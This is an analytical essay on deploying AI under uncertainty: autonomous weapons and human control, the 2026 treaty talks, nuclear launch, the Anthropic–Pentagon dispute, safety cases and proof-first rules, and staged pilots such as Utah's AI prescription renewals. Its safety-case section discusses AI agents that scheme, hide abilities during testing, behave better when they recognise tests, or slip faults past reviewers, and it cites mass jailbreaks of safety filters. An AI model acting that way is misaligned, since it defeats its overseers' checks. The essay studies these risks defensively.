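Suppose pilots kill 10 civilians in every 100 strikes and an autonomous weapon kills 6. An army that keeps its pilots to protect civilians' dignity then kills four more civilians per 100 strikes. People living under the flight path would presumably choose the weapon, and it is odd to protect their dignity in a way they would reject.

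The Red Cross committee replies that promoters of new weapons often promise more precision, yet the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a fair reason to distrust the promise, but it does not show that precise weapons fail to spare civilians in a given strike, because an army with precise weapons may also choose to attack more targets. That possibility is still a problem for Arkin, because if the autonomous weapon makes attacks so easy that the army carries out 200 strikes instead of 100, it will kill 12 civilians instead of 10.

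Human judgement is not reliable protection either. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Better use of that data might have saved everyone on the airliner.

Anyone who wants a human to decide whatever the system's record must therefore be willing to accept some extra deaths. The case for accepting them is weakest when it rests on dignity alone. It is stronger when it rests on the power to change course, because an army can usually limit where and when a weapon operates without making it less accurate. If there is enough time, the army can also use the machine's accuracy and keep the human decision by letting either the officer or the software stop an attack. There is usually enough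 time when the target is a building, but not when an enemy has to be hit within seconds.

### Approval in name only

In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, and had added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military rejected this account and said its analysts examine each target independently.

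If the officer's account is right, his approval satisfied none of the three arguments. He could not fairly be held responsible for a decision he had no means of assessing, he did not consider the person whose death he approved, and he had no realistic chance to change course. People also tend to defer to machines even when they have more time. For an approval to carry moral weight, the officer needs enough time and information to form a judgement, and he must be free to refuse without ruining his career. An army that cannot provide these things would be more honest if it called the weapon autonomous and applied the limits it thinks such weapons need.

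### What governments have agreed

A US Defense Department directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but American policy does not mention meaningful human control. The American government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts some supervised defences against sudden attacks on crewed ships and bases. It does not prohibit weapons that select human targets on their own.

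The wording has the advantage of letting a ship defend itself against 12 missiles. But an official who thought no human judgement was appropriate for some mission could claim to be following it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition is also vague, but it at least specifies what a person must understand and what the weapon must respond to.

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. By July 2026 an expert group had drafted a text that would ban using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The International Committee of the Red Cross supported the draft as a basis for a treaty, but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others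 to targeting objects that are military by nature. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the experts adopted a much weaker version in September.

The CCW states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describe the main positions:

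| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | a binding treaty, because the laws of war were not written for automated targeting |
| A coalition of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy | 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year |
| United States | voluntary norms, with each state imposing its own controls under existing law |
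| Russia | no negotiations on a binding treaty, because existing law already covers these weapons and states must also protect their defence interests |

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, a few objections were enough to stop them. According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, the proposal at about 2:00 am on Saturday 21 November was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 am, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

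The states then gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward, given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Løvold thinks states that want real limits will have to negotiate them elsewhere.

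The Red Cross committee regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Three days later, Spoljaric (2026), in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The committee does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, so its position does not rule out the warship's missile defences.

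The American and Russian argument is partly persuasive, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But those laws do not clearly forbid a weapon that attacks only lawful targets and that nobody can call off. States that object to such weapons on grounds of dignity or authority need a new rule, even if everyone obeys the existing laws.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. None of these commitments is a treaty, and no outside inspector checks whether they are kept.

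The usual example in favour of human control comes from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar had detected no missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

Petrov prevented an error, so his story on its own supports human control only until a machine becomes better than he was at recognising false alarms. But nobody can establish such a machine's record, because there have been no nuclear exchanges on which to test it. The power to change course also matters more here than anywhere else, since a president may have good reason not to retaliate even when the warning is correct. Retaliation would kill millions of people without saving the millions whom the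 incoming missiles would kill.

Even the Soviet Union, which feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, kept a human role in the decision to launch its nuclear missiles. It considered a fully automatic system, but the one it built, Perimeter, passed the decision to a few officers in a deep bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost.

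A promise to keep a human in control of launch still allows machines to handle much of the process leading up to the decision. If software assesses the warning and ranks the options, and the president has six minutes to choose, he may be in much the same position as the Patriot crew. The 2022 American commitment partly addresses this because it covers actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those critical to carrying it out.

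### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, but the two then failed to agree on how the military could use the model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

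Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in February 2026. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also thought the weapons would need proper oversight, because they could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops.

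The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but the department objected to letting any company dictate how it made operational decisions. A commander could reasonably worry if a supplier's conditions might prevent her from using a system in the middle of an operation. But American policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so permission for "all lawful purposes" could include them, whatever the department wanted at the time. The assurance Anthropic asked for would therefore have made a practical difference.

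The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate legal powers, and the company challenged both labels in court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one label unlawful. She considered it retaliation against the company, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

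The courts were deciding what the department could lawfully do to a supplier. That question is separate from whether a machine may choose whom to kill, and so is the question of whether companies should be able to set such limits. Anthropic's stated position on the weapons themselves is more permissive than Sparrow's or Heyns's. Amodei objected to the reliability and oversight of present systems, so a good enough record under proper oversight could in principle change his answer, while no record would change theirs.

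## The case for making developers prove safety first

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons depends on how reliable they are, so someone would have to show that they had become reliable enough. People who want safety proven before deployment give that job to the developer. If the developer can't show that its system is safe enough, the system isn't deployed, even if nobody can show that it is dangerous.

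Requiring developers to prove safety first can rule out a system whose estimated risk is below a fixed limit. Suppose a screening programme allows 5 missed cancers per 10,000 cleared scans. New software misses 4 in a trial of 10,000, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 10. The software passes if the programme goes by the best estimate, but fails if it goes by the top of the range. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes both ways of applying a limit, and adds that regulators could bar AI from some uses, in fields such as healthcare, while risk estimates are still very uncertain. The developer might need only a larger trial. If the software kept missing 4 in 10,000, the top of the range would fall just below 5 after about 200,000 cleared scans.

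### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how unlikely an uncontrollable chain reaction had to seem before the Manhattan Project's scientists would test the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

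Some philosophers objected that scientists need only report a probability and can leave the decision to someone else. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This reply is not fully convincing, because she could report a range and explain her doubts about it.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) uses "inductive risk" to mean the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She points out that scientists take such risks long before they report a result, in choices that officials never see. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists have since re-examined the same slides of rat liver twice and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven who did so in 1990, at the paper industry's request,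 could not agree on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will spare companies some needless regulation but may expose the public to more cancer.

People who test AI models face similar borderline cases. If a model gives a partly correct answer about how to grow a dangerous virus, someone must decide whether to count it as dangerous help. A company that counts all such answers as harmless can honestly report a low rate of dangerous help. A developer that has to prove safety should therefore disclose how it made these judgements as well as the final score.

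*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) turns the idea of inductive risk into a rule. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a regulator should approve a system only if

P(unsafe) ÷ P(safe) ≤ 1 ÷ L

If L is 100, the regulator should approve the system only when the chance that it is unsafe is about 1% or less. If L is 10,000, the chance must be about 0.01% or less.

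The rule also gives the number of tests a developer must run without a failure. Suppose a regulator sets L at 100 and initially thinks the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The developer then needs 915 tests if an unsafe system would cause harm once in 100 tries, and 92,097 if it would do so once in 10,000 tries. The larger number is beyond current practice.

The rule doesn't always favour caution. Delaying self-driving cars can also lead to deaths, so L may be close to 1 for them, and a regulator should then approve a car that is more likely safe than not. L may be enormous for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But applying the rule requires a starting probability and a value for L, and people may have no good basis for estimating either for new kinds of system.

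### When nobody knows the odds

The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Governments adopted a mild version at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, declaring that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. At a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Neither version specifies how plausible a danger must be, or how much to give up to avoid it.

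Philosophers have tried to make the principle more precise with a rule called maximin, which tells you to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own the rule is too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the option worth 7 or 6, even if the bad outcome has only a 1% chance. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore use maximin only when four conditions hold:

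1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. These outcomes are realistic possibilities.

According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree that it applies only to realistic threats.

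Suppose a power company wants to replace a reactor's protection system, which works well, with a new general-purpose AI model. The model would save a few salaries, and nobody can say how likely it is to fail in an emergency. All four conditions hold, so the company should keep the old system. By contrast, patients at a hospital with too few radiologists could gain a great deal from diagnostic software. People who disagree about releasing the most capable models often also disagree about whether the second condition holds, since these models might speed up medical research as well as help terrorists.

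In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. Almost any sensible rule recommends a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe. The conditions don't help when the precaution is expensive or might not work.

Critics of the precautionary principle, of whom the legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best known, argue that a weak version is trivial, because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking precautions. A strong version, which requires precaution against every plausible and serious danger, forbids everything, including the precaution itself. For example, if a hospital refuses to use diagnostic software because it might make unknown errors, tired radiologists may go on missing tumours, so the strong version forbids both using the software and refusing it.

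It can also be unclear which option is the cautious one. Hansson imagines a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink there. Losing the lake counts as a loss of 12, and harming the animals as a loss of 5. Under the maximin rule, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, they should choose the option that limits how much worse off they could be than if they had chosen correctly. Doing nothing when the chemical would have worked leaves them 7 worse off, while adding it needlessly leaves them 5 worse off, so they should add it.

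Steel considers several replies to Sunstein's objection and finds most of them inadequate. One is to ignore dangers that lack a minimum amount of evidence, but the dangers of using the software and of going without it may both meet that minimum. Another is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That doesn't help a regulator, because a ban is also an action by the regulator.

Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, which means matching the precaution to the danger. Part of this is a consistency test, under which a precaution is acceptable only if the version of the principle that recommends it would not also forbid it. A regulator who bans software because it could plausibly cause 100 deaths must check whether the ban could plausibly cause 100 deaths too. Keeping the reactor's old protection system would pass this test. A ban on diagnostic software might fail it, so the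 hospital should look for a milder precaution, such as having a radiologist read the scans as well.

This is a good reply, but it also limits the case for requiring proof first. Waiting has to meet the same test as deploying, so "no deployment without proof" can't be the right rule everywhere. The rule is most convincing when people already have a tolerable way of doing the job and the new system could cause a disaster.

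### What a safety case contains

Engineers in several dangerous industries present their proof as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with one top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons that would overturn a claim if true.

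In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues work through the example of RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million, at any time in the life of products that contain the agent's code.

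The team divided this allowance among the possible sources of harm. Half of it, 1 in 20,000, covers people misusing the agent. Another 1 in 40,000 covers the agent's mistakes, and the remaining 1 in 40,000 covers scheming, where the agent secretly pursues a goal the company does not share. A scheming agent could write harmful code or attack the company's systems. The draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to harmful code and leaves nothing for attacks on the company, so the figures do not yet add up.

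The argument about harmful code relies partly on physical limits that software cannot override, such as a cap on a robot's output. It also relies on checks that catch bad code before it enters the product:

| Claim | Evidence the company would need | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Several automated tools, which the agent cannot alter, check its code | a measurement of whether the tools miss the same faults | if they do, all of them together catch no more than one would |
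| Software examines the agent's whole history for harm spread over many changes | attempts to slip in faults split across two to five changes | nobody has used this check before, so there is no record to judge it by |
| Two engineers review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation | a trial comparing them with reviewers who do see it | a well-hidden fault gets past both engineers |
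| The company can suspend the agent and withdraw its code | a drill with a real alarm | bad code stays in the build until someone detects it |

None of the evidence in this table had been gathered yet. The team also listed the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open defeater (an unresolved objection).

RobotCorp first hoped to rely on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that this model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praised DeepMind for stating a clear claim, releasing its tests and acknowledging some of the reasons its argument might fail. But RobotCorp could not rely on the argument and kept it in its draft only as extra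 support. The argument covered only deployment inside Google, where Google's staff oversee the model, and customers who buy the model don't get that staff. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean a loss of more than $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. And an agent might not need stealth if it could act faster than its overseers could respond.

Barrett and colleagues started by asking whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent, and ended by asking whether it should pay for more safeguards and testing so that it could decide about deployment later. Demanding proof first ought to lead to this kind of decision, in which the company holds back but learns exactly which evidence to obtain. They concede that they never compared the cost of this work with the productivity RobotCorp would gain. One team member also worried that if tests can never settle what an AI agent can do, the company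 might face an endless series of such decisions.

### Showing that the decision-maker understands

A person can approve a convincing safety case without understanding why it is convincing. Barrett and colleagues think this danger is growing, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write documents that look coherent. They would require a decision-maker to show that she understands the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of being wrong, and why she chose this decision over the alternatives. She might have to explain the argument to a colleague without notes, predict which claims would weaken if the developer updated the model, or find errors planted by an expert.

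She would also keep a register of what she does not understand, recording how well she grasps each point and whether her decision depends on it. RobotCorp's head of product development doesn't need to know how Gemini works internally, because only the results matter to the decision. But the decision did depend on the origin of the 1 in 10,000 figure, which a team member playing the decision-maker did not understand at all. In such a case the decision-maker must find out, give good reasons for trusting someone who knows, or decline to decide.

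The register is the most useful part of the proposal because it makes it harder for a manager to say afterwards that she relied on the experts. But the team has not tried its tests on anyone, so nobody knows whether passing them leads to better decisions. In a large company, the chief executive may rely on a technical chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of them writes down a good reason for trusting the next, the paperwork could be complete even though nobody understands the whole argument.

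### What AI developers require of themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for handling the worst dangers from their models, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The 2025 versions work in roughly the same way. The company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, and if the model reaches a capability threshold, stronger safeguards must be in place before release. DeepMind's framework also calls for a safety case at that point, and Anthropic's calls for a similar "affirmative case".

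This is a limited form of proving safety first. The developer has to show that a model lacks certain abilities or that its safeguards are good enough, but only for the dangers on its list. Companies use capability thresholds because they can test abilities much more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. Comparing a model with a baseline is also easier than estimating that probability. A developer may have no idea how likely a biological attack is, but it can test whether people plan one better with its model than with a search engine.

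*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability thresholds leave out much of what makes harm likely, which makes it hard to judge how strong safeguards should be. It also argues that the thresholds are a poor guide to harms that no capability test reveals, such as violations of people's rights.

They also find that companies use different baselines, including human performance, the world before these models existed, the company's own last model and its competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6, although each increase would look small. European transport regulators also compare a new system with existing ones, but they require it to be no riskier than the state of the art, so the risk should not gradually rise.

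Safety tests are also uncertain. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies should set a safety margin in case testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities, the model improves after testing, or users get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave this margin out. The omission matters most to people who want proof of safety first, because the margin is meant to allow for these uncertainties.

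The frameworks also rarely add the risks together. If a model carried five independent 1% risks of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 5%, even if the company had judged each risk acceptable on its own. Companies often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, but outsiders know little about how they make that decision.

More safety cases would not solve all of this. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases were designed by engineers for mature technology and can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of. For a fast-changing model with many poorly understood risks, a safety case could create a false sense of safety. That is a good reason not to treat a safety case as conclusive, but a developer who can't write a convincing one still learns something important.

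### A decision under doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened security to make the model harder to steal. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but it chose safeguards on the assumption that it could.

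Anthropic's precaution was a sensible response to inductive risk. If the precaution was unnecessary, the company had spent some money and refused some harmless questions about biology, but if the danger was real, many people could have died without it. The precaution was also proportionate, because people could still use the model for almost everything else.

Someone who wants proof first would then ask for evidence that the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of these attacks may have had nothing to do with weapons, but they show why a company that can't rule out a dangerous ability shouldn't assume its filters will work.

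A developer might also rate a model's risk as low because of how the model behaved in tests. Suppose the developer's new model broke the testers' rules in 2% of trials, compared with 30% for its last model.

The drop would be progress, but only relative to an older model. A 2% rate in tests is not the rate of harm in normal use, where the model does far more work. The model might also behave better in tests because it recognises them.

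In a safety case, that possibility would be an open defeater for any claim that rests on the model's good behaviour in tests. Barrett and colleagues faced the same problem with RobotCorp's coding agent, which might have hidden its abilities during testing. Their draft still includes the claim that the agent is incapable of scheming, but it relies more on checks of the code the agent writes. They expect to remove the claim from a future version. The developer could similarly support a low rating by showing that its controls would prevent serious damage even if the model behaved much worse in use than in tests.

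## The case for limited and reversible deployment under uncertainty

A developer can test a model for months and still not know how it will behave once thousands of people use it in ways the testers never considered. Supporters of limited deployment conclude that some doubts can be resolved only by deploying the model. They would accept more uncertainty when a deployment is small, closely watched and easy to undo. A hospital might reasonably let new software renew 50 prescriptions that a doctor checks the same day, but letting it renew 50,000 unchecked would be reckless.

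### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience using it to judge its benefits and risks. A bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years still is. Anyone who introduces an experimental technology is running an experiment on society, and van de Poel thinks they should run it deliberately and responsibly.

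Van de Poel would introduce a new technology gradually and correct it along the way. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what to change. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard. Van de Poel thinks the usual response, trying to predict the effects better, will always miss some surprises and can draw attention to the wrong dangers, such as tiny robots that consume the planet.

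His 16 conditions for doing so come from four principles of medical ethics:

| Principle | What the people in charge should do |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Learn what they can by other means first, monitor and contain the risks, expand gradually, stay able and willing to stop, avoid becoming locked in, and preserve society's ability to cope with surprises |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits, and settle who is responsible for what |
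| Respect autonomy | Inform people, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, and let people influence the experiment and leave it |
| Be fair | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they gain, share risks and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it |

Under the first condition, a company cannot skip laboratory tests and learn from its customers instead. The condition on benefits is weaker than a cost-benefit test, because nobody can weigh benefits against unidentified risks. Van de Poel does not intend the list as a checklist, and any condition can give way to a stronger moral reason. Two regulators could therefore apply it to the same system and reach opposite decisions.

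### Four stages for a robot that keeps learning

Van Lier and colleagues build on this idea for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They would accept the residual risk only if it is limited, justified and open to revision. A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account how long it lasts and whether small harms add up. A household robot could pass even if it often drops cups, but could fail if it might very occasionally burn the house down. The judgement must stay open to revision because circumstances change. They give the example of playground equipment that has begun to burn children as the climate warms.

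They divide a robot's introduction into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the robot | The developer makes it reliable and checks that its appearance does not mislead people about its abilities | Nobody can credibly limit the harm, even with more tests, stronger safeguards or narrower use |
| Choosing a setting | People who know the setting list what could go wrong there | They find the remaining risk unacceptable, so the robot goes back for more work or stays out |
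| Trial in an organisation | A hospital or museum, for example, widens the robot's role in steps and removes unwanted behaviour | Problems appear, so the organisation changes the trial or ends it |
| Private use | People use the robot at home, within limits set during the trial | A monitoring team disables a faulty robot and removes it, or an owner who misuses one loses their licence |

The order is sensible, because a hospital has staff who can notice a problem and intervene, while someone living alone may not. But the framework includes no pass marks, and van Lier and colleagues leave open who would enforce the stages and how they would apply to language models. Language models can spread faster than robots, because a company has to build and deliver each robot but can offer a chatbot to millions of people overnight.

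### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying a staged approach to letting software renew prescriptions. Since January 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic has handled renewal requests under an agreement that suspends some state rules on who may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects and other medicines. The software also checks a record of what pharmacies have dispensed.

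Doctors withdraw from the process in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals directly and a doctor checks every one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals and the office's approval before it can move to the second phase. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills provide little evidence of how the software handles antidepressants.

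The original list of 192 drugs left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, as the office explains in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The state later removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. But the original list included metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office considers kidney tests relevant, according to the same memorandum.

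Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. TechTarget reported that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Counting a second doctor's opinion, at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

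Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree, but its benchmarks have no pass marks. For a second company, Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an agreement rate above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic would miss the 98% threshold even with the second opinions included.

A disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous error. About three months into the pilot, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and described the worst disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found possible ways to manipulate the software, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

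The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. Those doctors also relied on the information the software had gathered. The pharmacy record does not include laboratory results, hospital notes or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The office concedes that such information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. It still chose not to require full health records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free remote appointment.

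Seven months after the launch, doctors were still checking every renewal in advance, so these results come from supervised use. The American College of Physicians objects to removing that check, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In the third phase, no doctor would look at 90–95% of renewals unless the software flagged them or a pharmacist or the patient asked for a doctor.

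### How fast to expand

If software has renewed n prescriptions without a dangerous error, a standard statistical rule puts its error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A cautious regulator could let the next stage risk no more than one expected error at that rate. If the next stage adds m renewals, then

m × 3/n ≤ 1, so m ≤ n/3

After 1,000 renewals without an error, the company could add 333, then 444, then 593. The total grows by a third at each stage, so it would reach a million after about 24 stages, or two years at one stage a month.

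The pace depends heavily on how many errors the regulator will risk. If it allows ten expected errors per stage, the company needs only five stages. If it allows a tenth of an error, the company needs 211, which would take more than 17 years at one stage a month. Each stage must also last long enough for harm to appear, since a drug that slowly damages the kidneys may seem fine for the first 30 days. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the next stage shrinks to about a fifth of n. A serious error should halt the expansion until someone finds the cause.

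Utah's schedule is much faster. After 250 renewals without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, so the next 1,000 could include 12 such errors. The cautious rule would allow only 83 more renewals.

Whether Utah's step is too large depends on whether doctors can catch the software's errors before they cause serious harm. If the software wrongly renews an allergy pill, a doctor who checks the case a week later can usually stop it before it does much harm. But if it wrongly renews a blood thinner and the patient has a brain haemorrhage, that check comes too late. In May the office proposed stricter rules for three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding. Patients would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days, and have a doctor review the treatment twice a year after that. It makes sense to expand more slowly for these drugs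 than for allergy pills.

### Subjects who have not consented

Critics object that a social experiment turns people into test subjects. Van de Poel shares Hansson's worry that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, and adds that people cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about. He relies instead on democratic approval and on people's rights to influence the experiment and to leave it. Since a majority might approve an experiment that sacrifices a minority, he also includes the conditions on fairness.

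Utah meets several of these conditions. Patients are told that they are dealing with AI, agree to take part and can ask for a doctor at any point. The office acts under a law passed by the state legislature. But Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the pilot was a doctor. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only afterwards, and in April it called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined to suspend it because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The office has since set up a working group with the board, but the group would have been more useful before the launch.

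Compensation was another weak point. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If these terms had held up in court, injured patients would have borne most of the cost of an experiment meant to benefit everyone. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

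### Disasters too rare for a small trial

A failure that happens once in a million uses has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000. Small trials are good at finding common faults, but a rare one may not appear until the system is in wide use.

This is tolerable for prescription renewals, because one bad decision usually harms one patient and the company can then suspend the software. But if a system's first serious failure could kill thousands of people, its developer should prove it is safe before deploying it. Some releases also cannot be reversed. For example, once a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies if it later discovers a danger.

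### Updates that change the system

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many of its referrals too cautious. This could help patients, but the new version would approve cases that the old one sent to a doctor. The 91% agreement rate does not cover those cases, some of which may be the hardest.

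A regulator could send every new version back to the first phase. But if a company ran one stage a month and went back to 1,000 renewals after each monthly update, it would never get past 1,333, so it would have to stop improving the software to expand.

A better solution is to run the new version on past cases and have doctors review every case where its decision differs. If an update changes 2% of decisions, most of the evidence about the other 98% still applies. This works less well if the update also changes the questions the chatbot asks, because the past conversations would then have gone differently.

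### When people come to depend on the system

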